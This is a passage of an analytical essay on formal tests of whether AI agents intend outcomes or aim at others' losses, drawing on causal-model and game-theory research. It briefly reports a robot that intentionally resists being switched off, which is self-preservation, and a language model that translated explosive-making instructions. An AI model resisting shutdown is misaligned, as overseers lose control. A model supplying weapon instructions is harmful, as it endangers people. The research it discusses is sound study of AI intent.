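E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* as π would leave it in *W*]

and if no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. E[*U*] is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs.

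Suppose that on one night in five, the mayor loses the same support to an unrelated scandal, whatever the boss does. The boss must decide whether to publish before knowing about the scandal, and still gains 10 if the mayor falls and loses 1 by publishing. Publishing yields 9, while keeping quiet yields 10 × 0.2, or 2. If the mayor's fall were guaranteed on nights without a scandal, keeping quiet would yield 10. Guaranteeing the fall on scandal nights changes nothing, so those nights are not part of the minimal set. The boss therefore intentionally causes the mayor's fall on ordinary nights, but not on nights when the scandal would have caused it anyway.

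Ward and colleagues found two faults in the earlier definition of bringing about an outcome, and illustrated both with a program that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. The program gets the most utility when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether this happens. Under the earlier definition, the program still intends the user to fall asleep. It also does not intend the user to watch while awake, even though it chose its recommendations to bring this about, because watching while awake is only the second-best result.

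Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already accepted part of this criticism. They noted that people who buy lottery tickets *hope* to win the jackpot but hardly intend to, and suggested that it may make sense to count every reasonably good outcome. The new definition keeps their underlying idea almost unchanged. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent who intends to affect a variable under the old definition intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes under the new one. They also kept the requirement of a minimal set, so their definition still leaves out the student's job unless someone adds the extra variable.

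### Intention and causation

A theorem rules out the fault with the sleeping user by showing that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The term comes from Halpern's work on causation, which improves on the simple idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have thrown his own rock had she not thrown hers, the simple idea doesn't count her throw as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered anyway. Halpern's definition holds fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

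To see why the theorem holds for a single outcome, suppose the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting. Fixing the outcome there would then make no difference to the agent's utility, so a minimal choice of settings would leave that setting out. Agents therefore cannot intentionally cause what they believe they cannot influence.

The theorem refers to the agent's own model because people can be wrong about what they are causing. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's own model the pedestrian and the uncle were different people, so he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death, even though he had wanted it.

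### Testing behaviour instead of beliefs

A system's beliefs are often hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural version of their definition. An experimenter fixes an outcome in the real environment and observes whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and the outcome belongs to a minimal set with this effect, the system behaviourally intends the outcome. The experimenter does not need to know the system's utility function. The method resembles the experiments in which Kenton and colleagues moved the cheese and changed the ice.

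Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural and subjective versions agree under two conditions. The system must choose the best policy under every possible intervention, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when the policy yields strictly more utility. Without the second condition, a boss who lost nothing by publishing might publish out of habit even when the victim was certain to fall anyway. The experimenter would see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the boss had never intended the fall.

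The behavioural test can also attribute intentions to a program that has none. A badly designed program, for example, might pass because it changes its policy for no good reason whenever someone alters its environment. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers a very broad range of systems and best suits those that behave most like rational agents.

Ward and colleagues applied it first to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end. A program trained on that version kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, where it was certain to get the coin. Ward and colleagues therefore concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading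 for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The coin could still have been one of several reasons, like one of Alice's reasons for giving. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to test every relevant set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues found infeasible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suspected that the general problem is computationally intractable, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

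### GPT-4, the banana and the explosive

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that much stronger models have since overtaken. They "fixed" an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, and counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy:

- A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues inferred that it had intended the user to seek medical help.
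- On instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 answered a question about breakfast with a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana, it dropped the riddle. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept steering towards bananas, so "apple" was not an intended outcome.
- In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user had said the word. Saying "monkey" therefore counted as an intended means.

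The last case was less straightforward. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order* to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offered two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it resembles the man who did not recognise his uncle, and the test is wrong. Alternatively, it already knew, and the extra sentence led it to put being harmless above being helpful. In that case, they thought, teaching the user may have been intentional. This second explanation seems too generous to the test, because a model that translates in order to be helpful,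 knowing what the user will learn, could be like Strategic Bomber, who foresees the harm without needing it.

In either case, the added sentence both fixed an outcome and gave GPT-4 a cue about the explosive. The aspirin example has a similar weakness, since a patient waiting for an ambulance needs different advice from one who has not called for help.

All the language-model examples have a more basic problem, which is that GPT-4 observes the prompt before it replies in Ward and colleagues' model of these conversations, so one unchanging policy can give different replies to different prompts. In the same way, a thermostat follows one rule even though it turns the boiler off when the room is already warm. If a change of output were enough, the thermostat would pass the fixed-outcome test for warming the room, and so would any lookup table with suitable rows. Ward and colleagues recognised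 that it is unclear how far terms such as "agent" and "policy" fit language models. Their examples show how an experimenter might use the test, but they are weak evidence about what GPT-4 intended.

### Do the definitions match what the law requires?

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew up twelve requirements for a definition of intent, based mainly on English and American criminal law. They were meant to help programmers and courts, but they also provide an independent standard for judging the two formal accounts. The table covers eight of them:

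| Requirement | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had a choice | Met | Met |
| The agent believes that the act can cause the result | Not always met | Met |
| An unlikely result can be intended | Met, if the result is the best one possible | Met |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what is foreseeable | Met | Met, but not by the behavioural version alone |
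| Failure does not cancel an intention | Met | Met |
| Necessary means to an intended end count | Usually met | Usually met |
| Future results count only if the agent is committed to acting | Outside the basic version, which covers single acts | Met, because the agent chooses a whole policy |
| Almost certain side effects count as "obliquely" intended | Not met | Not met |

Several of these requirements come from specific cases. An assassin who shoots from so far away that a hit is very unlikely still intends to kill, since otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. Someone who plants a fake bomb that undercover police sold them as real intends an explosion, even though it cannot happen. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official because the bribe was his means of exposing it.

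The difference in the last row of the table is deliberate. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a plane owner who blows up the plane for the insurance money, killing everyone on board. The owner values the money at 100 and a shopping trip, the only alternative, at 1. If the deaths are worth −20 to the owner, planting the bomb yields 80. If the owner were certain to get the money either way, shopping would yield 101, so the owner would go shopping instead. If the people on board were certain to die either way, shopping would yield −19, so the owner would still plant the bomb. Under the definition, the owner therefore intends to get the money but not to kill anyone.

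No court would stop at direct intent, so Ashton added a definition of oblique intent. It covers a side effect that is almost certain to follow from the act itself, or to follow if the act achieves its intended result. The second condition covers the passengers' deaths even if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the passengers are almost certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds. The definition does not refer to the owner's utility function.

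A prosecutor needs oblique intent, but it is too broad for telling threats from hard bargaining, as is the Model Penal Code's category of knowledge. Failing the last requirement is therefore an advantage here. Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is also too broad. It lets an observer infer that a result was an aim merely because the agent had an alternative less likely to cause it. Strategic Bomber could have stayed at home, so under this definition he would directly intend to destroy the school.

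Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that proposes its own definition for agents making a series of decisions under uncertainty, calls consensus an open problem. It also quotes a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that describes the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell".

### Programs without a utility function or a causal model

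Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a utility for every combination of variable values, including impossible ones. Ashton asks how much the plane owner would value an insurance payment for a plane that did not explode. If that combination is worth 100, the owner would prefer it to an explosion. If it is worth nothing, because insurers never pay for intact planes, the utility function already contains causal information that belongs in the equations.

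The same question arises for the boss's planner, which calculates how much support the mayor would lose through each outlet. It may not assign a value to a world where the mayor loses the support but no outlet receives the file. An observer applying the test would then have to supply one. The obvious choice is to count the lost support at its usual value, but then the observer's choice determines the answer, rather than anything in the program.

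Many programs lack the causal model as well. A *model-free* reinforcement learner finds out by trial and error which acts tend to bring reward, without learning to predict what its acts will do. After training, it looks up or calculates an act for each situation. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such a program can still have intentions. They start from the legal scholar Antony Duff's account, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about and act because of that belief. On their view, reward takes the place of the desire, and training takes the place of the belief because it makes an act more frequent if the act has led to reward.

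Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the trained program cannot predict anything. They conclude that the program can perhaps be called intentional only when considered together with its training environment. This suggests applying the fixed-outcome test to the training. Suppose someone trained the boss's program in thousands of simulated cities, with a reward whenever a mayor lost support and a small penalty for sending a file. An experimenter could repeat the training in cities where every mayor loses support anyway. If the new program learns not to send files, the original learned to send them because that made mayors lose support.

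The experiment would test the training rather than the finished program, and it would leave out some of what the law requires. The agent's own beliefs are decisive under Ashton's requirements, but this program has none. Nobody could establish that it had mistaken one file for another, the way the man in the car failed to recognise his uncle. Without the training data, it might also be impossible to work out why the program acts as it does.

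*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition of Ward and colleagues but assesses intent at the level of design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This works well for a land mine, which is built to injure people, but less well for a program that finds its own means. Suppose a designer builds a system to collect debts, and the system discovers that ruining one debtor frightens the rest. The ruin was no part of the reason for the system's structure, though it may be why the system acts.

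In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a method that doesn't use utilities or causal models. It scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features of its behaviour: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels. A hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and revises them without being asked scores about 3.0, which puts it on the second-highest level and would call for stricter human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the scores. Even a reliable score would measure how much a system behaves like something with intentions, not which of its effects it intends. The contract assistant would get the same score whether it put one party at a disadvantage as a means of closing the deal or as a side effect of tidying up a clause.

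The boss's two-row program would presumably score close to zero. It contains no utilities or predictions, and its rule stays the same whatever outcome an experimenter fixes, so the fixed-outcome test detects no intention in it. Experimenters can still apply the test to the boss's choice of rows, or to the training that selected them, but if the rows are random, there is no such process to test.

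## What is it to aim at another agent's loss?

The fixed-outcome test identifies which effects are an agent's reason for acting. The forum's definition of a threat needs a narrower test, because it concerns the victim's utility. The crime boss may intend the file to reach a newspaper, or the mayor to resign, without caring whether the mayor minds. A definition of purposeful harm has to distinguish this boss from one who acts because the mayor minds.

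### Ends, means and side effects

Let A be the agent who acts and B the agent who suffers. A lowers B's utility *as an end* if, other things being equal, A prefers B's utility to be lower. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. These conditions can be narrow, as with a vengeful agent that values harm only to those it believes have done wrong.

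A lowers B's utility *as a means* if B's loss helps bring about something else A wants. For example, a boss might ruin one mayor to frighten the others, or an agent might punish cheats only to discourage cheating, which Macé and colleagues distinguish from vengefulness. B's loss is a *side effect* if it is no part of A's reason for acting, as when a builder takes the fastest route and people happen to live on it.

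An agent A can lower another agent B's utility only by bringing about some event that B dislikes. A may want that event because B dislikes it or for an unrelated reason. In an American folktale, Br'er Fox catches Br'er Rabbit and wants to hurt him as badly as possible. The rabbit begs for any fate except being thrown into the briar patch, so the fox throws him in. The rabbit, who grew up among briars, runs away. He could control the fox by lying because the fox was aiming at whatever the rabbit disvalued most. The lie would not have worked on a fox who only wanted to eat him.

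An example from Ward and colleagues resembles the hungry fox. A robot has to fetch coffee, so it intentionally resists anyone who tries to switch it off first. This frustrates the person at the switch, but the robot would try just as hard to stay on if that person wanted it on. It aims to stay on, which the person happens not to want.

### Does "minimise" depend on the scale?

The forum definition refers to minimising a utility function, although utility has no natural zero or unit. This doesn't matter if A's only goal is to minimise B's utility, because the outcome B likes least gets the lowest number on any scale. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (2021) explains that a positive rescaling of a player's utility does not change that player's best responses. If A's utility is B's with the sign changed, rescaling B's utility also rescales A's, and A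 keeps choosing the same acts.

Most spiteful agents want things for themselves too, and economists often model them with a weight. In the version in *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014), a bidder in an auction maximises

(1 − α) × own payoff − α × rivals' payoffs.

The bidder is selfish when α = 0 and aims only to minimise its rivals' profit when α = 1. For α below 1, dividing the bidder's objective by 1 − α gives "own gain minus *k* times B's utility", where *k* = α/(1 − α).

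Bidders' payoffs are in money, so a given weight has a clear meaning, but two agents' utilities have no common unit. If we multiply B's utilities by ten, an agent with *k* = 0.02 will behave differently unless we also reduce *k* to 0.002. A value of *k* therefore has no clear meaning until we choose a scale for B's utilities. Whatever the scale, though, A would give up a definite amount of its own gain to cause B a particular loss.

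Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, model spite without the weight. Their agents maximise their own payoffs and lower other people's only when doing so doesn't reduce their own. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who is going to lose anyway can raise the winner's price by bidding just below the winning bid. Real bidders may do something similar. In Israel's 5G spectrum auction in 2020, the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior set of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive complained, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us".

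Even if that is true, the rivals need not have wanted to hurt Cellcom for its own sake. Aradhye and colleagues note that telecoms companies also compete outside the auction, where a company that has overpaid may be weaker.

### Reversing the victim's preferences

On the forum's proposal, A harms B on purpose if A's act depends on B disvaluing it. This suggests a *preference-reversal test* of whether A would still do the act if B's preferences were reversed. The comparison below between this test and the fixed-outcome test is a new, unpublished derivation.

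The test has to use the preferences A believes B has, because Br'er Fox was wrong about the rabbit's preferences and still meant to hurt him. The reversal must also be an intervention that leaves A's other beliefs unchanged. Suppose an oil company drills wherever a better-informed rival objects most, because the objections reveal where the oil is. If the rival objected to a different site, the company would drill there instead, even though it has no interest in upsetting anyone. If we reverse the rival's preferences but leave the company's beliefs about the oil unchanged, the company still drills in the same place, and the test correctly finds that it isn't aiming at the rival's loss.

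It is not enough either that an agent's choice depends on B's preferences. Someone may give a friend concert tickets because the friend loves the band. If the friend were certain to get tickets anyway, the giver would keep the money, so the friend's pleasure is an intended effect. If the friend hated the band, the giver would not buy the tickets. The giver's choice depends on the friend's preferences as much as the fox's choice depends on the rabbit's, but the giver is trying to satisfy those preferences.

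According to the preference-reversal test, A aims at B's loss only if A believes the act is worse for B than some alternative and would be willing to switch to that alternative if B's preferences were reversed. The alternative would then be worse for B, so A would be choosing what B dislikes in both cases.

### The road through B's planet

A numerical example shows where the two tests disagree. Let A be the builder, and treat the planet's inhabitants as a single agent, B. A road through the planet is worth 10 to A and −100 to B. A road around it is worth 9 to A and 0 to B. A maximises its own gain minus *k* times B's utility, so going through scores 10 + 100*k* and going around scores 9. If B's preferences were reversed, B's utility from the road through the planet would be 100, and going through would score 10 − 100*k*.

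| A's utility | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.005 | *k* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the planet | 10 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Around it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Around it, if A were certain to gain 10 anyway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Around it, if B were certain to lose 100 anyway | 9 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Around it, if both were certain | 10 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Through the planet, with B's preferences reversed | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, A intends B's loss if that loss belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. With *k* = 0, guaranteeing A's gain is enough by itself, so B's loss is a side effect. Reversing B's preferences doesn't change the route either, so A doesn't aim at B's loss under either test.

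With *k* = 0.005, going around is as good as going through only if B's loss and A's gain are both certain, so A intends both. Yet A would still go through the planet if B's preferences were reversed, because going through would be worth 9.5 to A and going around 9. The tests give different results for every *k* between 0 and 0.01. Above 0.01, A would go around if B's preferences were reversed, so B's loss is a purpose under both tests.

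A simpler fixed-outcome test, which considers one outcome at a time, would miss B's loss at every value of *k*. Even if B were certain to lose 100, the direct road would still be better for A by 1. The same difficulty arose when Louis wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead.

The formal definition counts B's loss as one of A's reasons, but the reversal test also requires that reason to be strong enough to change what A does. With *k* = 0.005, B's loss is worth 0.5 to A and the better road is worth 1. A welcomes the destruction but would have gone ahead without the extra 0.5, so B gains nothing by hiding its preferences from A. If *k* were above 0.01, B could save the planet by convincing A that it wanted the planet destroyed.

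The threshold of 0.01 depends on the scale of B's utility. If we recorded the same loss as −1000, the threshold would be 0.001. The test on any scale is whether B's loss is worth more to A than the better road.

Part of the forum's proposal suggests a stricter test, which is whether A would do the same to someone who did not care at all. A would go through the planet in that case whatever the value of *k*, because 10 is more than 9. By this test, A aims at B's loss only if it makes a sacrifice to do the harm. If the road through the planet were worth 8 to A instead of 10, A would build it only if *k* were above 0.01, and would go around if B were indifferent. By all the tests, including the simple fixed-outcome test, A would then be aiming at B's loss.

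### Killing a witness

A gangster kills a witness to stop her from testifying. He would leave her alone if she were certain to die of an illness before the trial, so he intends her death as a means of silencing her. But he would still kill her if she wanted to die, or if she were certain to be miserable but able to testify. He therefore intends her death without aiming at the loss of utility it causes her.

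The preference-reversal test thus identifies only agents whose conduct depends on what the victim dislikes. These are the agents that someone with a policy of ignoring threats hopes to influence. The test is not a general test of intentional harm, let alone guilt, because a murderer who doesn't care what the victim wants is no better than one who does.

### Chess and other zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) calls such a game "chess-like" if its only possible results are a win (1 for the winner, −1 for the loser) or a draw (0 for both). Since either player can gain only at the other's expense, everyone who plays chess may seem to aim at another agent's loss.

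The standard way for a computer to play such games is minimax search, a name that also sounds hostile. The program generates its possible moves, the replies to each, its own next moves and so on, to some depth. It scores each final position, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program. It then works backwards, taking the highest score wherever it has the move and the lowest wherever the opponent does. "Minimising" therefore describes what the opponent is assumed to do to the program's score, and the opponent's utility does not appear in the calculation.

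A chess program intends to win, because it would have no reason to search for good moves if it were certain to win anyway. If its opponent is a parent who would like to lose, the program still plays for checkmate, whereas a player who wanted to annoy the parent would try to lose. So the program aims at checkmate, which opponents usually dislike, rather than at displeasing them.

If the program knew what the parent wanted, it might choose different moves, since it could rely on weak replies and take shortcuts. The reversal test should therefore be based on where the moves lead, not on whether every move stays the same.

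A game can be zero-sum even if the players' utilities have no common unit. *Polytime Algorithms for One-to-Many Matching Games* (2021) gives a theorem by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou that if two players' preferences are exactly opposed, even over gambles, each player's utility is the other's with the sign changed, apart from a choice of scale. In these games, maximising one's own utility is therefore the same policy as minimising the opponent's, so nobody can tell from ordinary play which a player is pursuing.

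The two aims come apart in other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, compare two cautious rules. Under *maximin*, a player makes its own worst possible payoff as high as it can. Under *minimax*, it makes the opponent's best possible payoff as low as it can. The two rules coincide in two-player zero-sum games, but not in a game like this one, in which A decides whether to open a border and B chooses between two replies:

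| | B trades a lot | B trades a little |
|---|---|---|
| A opens the border | A 3, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |
| A closes the border | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Opening the border guarantees A at least 2, so a maximin player opens it. Closing it prevents B from getting more than 1, so a minimax player closes it, even though A does worse whatever B replies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to use maximin but must know the opponent's to use minimax. A program that contains no information about B's payoffs therefore cannot use minimax against B, even if its chess looks aggressive.

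A player may also care about the difference between the two payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that this turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one, because a lead of 3 for one player is a deficit of 3 for the other. In the example, opening the border could leave A behind by 1, while closing it guarantees a tie, so a cautious player who cares only about the difference closes it. In our notation, this player has *k* = 1 when both payoffs are measured on the table's scale.

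### Punishing a defector

In the theory of repeated games, self-interested players may minimise an opponent's payoff on purpose. Suppose A and B trade every week. B gets 3 a week by trading honestly but can get 5 in any one week by cheating. If A stops trading, B can get at most 1, and if A raids B's warehouse, B can get at most 0. Raiding is A's *minmax punishment*, the action that makes B's payoff as low as possible when B responds in the best way available.

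*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) calls the resulting figure, here 0, B's reservation value. It uses such punishments to prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of agreements. In its proof for two players, both switch to their minimax strategies for a set number of rounds after anyone deviates. In an earlier version of the theorem, by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein, the punishment lasts only long enough to cancel the deviator's gain. B gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 in a week of raids, so one week is enough.

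Raids lower A's payoff too, so A may be tempted to skip them. In the earlier theorem, a player who fails to punish is the next to be punished, and so on without end. But no arrangement can give punishers the necessary incentive if their payoffs are identical to the deviator's, since they would suffer every loss they inflicted (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*).

By both tests, A aims at B's loss when it adopts a policy of raiding cheats. If a court were certain to take 3 from B after any cheating, A would not need the policy, so A intends B's loss as a means of preventing cheating. If B enjoyed raids and hated gifts, A would do better to threaten gifts. The preference-reversal test can therefore detect agents who use another's loss as a means, as well as those who want it as an end.

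Yet B's utility does not appear in A's utility function. A stops once the punishment has cancelled B's gain from cheating, whereas an agent who wanted B's loss for its own sake would have a reason to continue. If the policy works, B never cheats and the raids never happen.

### Spite in biology

Biologists define spite by its effects, so even bacteria can be spiteful. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020), a spiteful behaviour is one that reduces the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient. Fitness here means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Natural selection favours a behaviour under Hamilton's rule if

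−*c* + *rb* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* is the effect on the recipient and *r* is their genetic relatedness. For spite, *c* is positive and *b* is negative, so *r* must be negative as well. If an organism gives up 1 unit of fitness to take 5 from another, for example, *r* must be below −0.2.

Relatedness is a relative measure, so it can be negative. This requires the actor to be less genetically similar to its victims than to the individuals who benefit when the victims stop competing with them. Negative relatedness makes −*r* resemble the weight *k*, but the harm is more like a means than an end, since it spreads the actor's genes by helping closer relatives.

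Most harmful behaviour in nature is selfish by this definition. Patel and colleagues reanalysed a model of "super-territories", which are larger than their owners need and which some biologists had explained as spite. They found that the owners benefit, because their offspring face less competition. They concluded that spite can evolve only if the actor can direct harm at less similar individuals. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* describes a possible exception. In its model, organisms reduce their own fitness to damage the environment for later generations, whoever they turn out to be.

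### Do people pay to hurt others?

Spite in this evolutionary sense is rare. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes it from psychological spite, and notes that people are surprisingly willing to accept a loss to harm others. Economists have tried to measure this willingness with money, which gives them a common unit that utility lacks.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, recruited 40 students in Tilburg and paid them to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, both members of a pair could secretly destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves. When the victims could see exactly what their partners had done, students chose to destroy money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. When the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, which made it hard to tell who was responsible,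 the figure rose to 39.4 per cent.

The students may have enjoyed their partners' losses, but they may also have enjoyed the act of destruction. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, represents these motives as separate terms in a utility function, with a fixed reward for destroying anything and another term that grows with the damage. The fixed-outcome test would distinguish them. If the partner were certain to lose the money anyway, a student who enjoyed the act would still press the button, while one who cared only about the damage would have no reason to.

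The results don't show which of these motives the students had. Across all the hidden decisions, students destroyed 20.4 per cent of the maximum, but when they did destroy something, they averaged about half the maximum. Someone who cared only about the damage should have destroyed the full 80 cents, though larger amounts were harder to hide.

Fear is another possible motive. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and prevent the partner from doing the same to them. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. The players who used it were harming their partners to protect themselves. Fear does not explain every case, because destruction rates were 11 and 15.5 per cent in two other experiments where the victim could not strike back.

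When two players choose simultaneously and only once, destroying the other's money cannot protect one's own. Abbink and Herrmann ran such an experiment, in which players paid 1 unit for every 5 they destroyed. By the same arithmetic as in the biological example, a purely spiteful player would pay this if *k*, measured in money, were above 0.2. When players could hide what they had done, 25.8 per cent destroyed money, and 56.3 per cent of those expected the other player to do the same. They seem to have been motivated more by revenge for a wrong they expected to suffer than by self-protection.

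Others may want equality. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), most participants gave up some of their own money to "burn" other people's. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to a dislike of unfair differences in income. Someone with that motive might burn a rich monk's money even if the monk would be glad to lose it, so they would not be aiming to reduce the monk's utility.

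A language model can produce the same behaviour. In a transcript in *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B starts a game by choosing a cooperative option. After its opponent makes an aggressive move, it switches to an option that gives it four fewer points and lowers the opponent's score. The paper describes this as envy, but a wish for revenge or a higher relative score would lead to the same choice. To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter could guarantee the opponent's low score in advance, or tell the model that the opponent is trying to lose points, and see whether the model still gives up the four points.

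## Can a program's aim be found out from its code or behaviour?

Even if an experimenter knew from tests what a program would do in any situation, they might be unable to work out its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for agents that may not be rational.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each act in each situation, and the planner turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. The paper proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

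The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. This planner fits every reward function equally well, so the boss's program might have the aim of minimising the mayor's utility, maximising it or doing something unrelated. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result by letting the observer invent an environment for the program, whereas here the observer knows the environment and is unsure only of the program's competence.

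### The enemy and the hopeless friend

The theorem has a less artificial version than the one with a planner that ignores its reward function. Suppose the boss's program can encounter only two situations. In a normal week, publishing a secret lowers the mayor's support by ten points. In a week when the mayor is in mourning, the same attack disgusts voters and raises the mayor's support by five points. The program publishes only in the normal week. Let the mayor's utility be the mayor's support, and let *R* be the amount of support the mayor loses.

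| Situation | Act | *R* (mayor's loss) | −*R* (mayor's gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | Publish (chosen) | 10 | −10 |
| Normal week | Keep quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Week of mourning | Publish | −5 | 5 |
| Week of mourning | Keep quiet (chosen) | 0 | 0 |

On one explanation, the program is a capable enemy that wants the mayor to lose support and picks the act with the highest *R*. On the other, it is an incompetent friend that wants the mayor to gain support but always picks the act with the lowest −*R*. Both explanations predict the same act in each week, and would do so in any other situation. Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function. If *p* is the enemy's planner, the friend's is −*p*, and −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

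The preference-reversal test cannot distinguish the enemy from the hopeless friend either. Suppose the mayor secretly wants to leave office, and the program knows it. The enemy would now protect the mayor's support. The hopeless friend would try to destroy that support but end up protecting it. Under the test, both therefore count as aiming at the mayor's loss. This is the right result for the mayor, because the friend is exactly as dangerous as the enemy and responds to the same things. Such tests remain usable despite the theorem, since they examine only how the policy depends on the victim's preferences. But the theorem does mean that nobody can infer hostility, as opposed to reliable incompetence, from the policy alone.

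The difference matters more to someone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

A preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject the story of the hopeless friend, even though the story seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The two explanations have nearly the same length, because turning the enemy into the friend takes only two minus signs, however complicated the original pair was.

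A small difference in length can still matter. If the minus signs add five bits, a prior that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit favours the enemy by 32 to 1. But those five bits depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for finding the lowest number and a short name for the mayor's support would favour the friend.

Preferring short explanations also fails to rule out a planner that ignores its reward function. Every explanation has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Adding that the program follows this policy whatever its reward function is makes that description only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting running time as well as length does not exclude this explanation.

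Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a human being would be longer than these degenerate ones, because it must include the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this argument as a conjecture about humans, and it is less convincing for a small program built from a reward function and a search routine.

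An observer therefore has to assume something about the planner that observing the policy cannot show. We can rule out the hopeless friend by assuming that agents choose what is better by their own standards more often than what is worse. Researchers often go further and assume that an agent's mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic, and hope that weaker assumptions will be enough. One weaker assumption is that an agent gets easy choices right. People must already share such assumptions, or they would not agree as often as they do about what their neighbours want.

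### What the code adds

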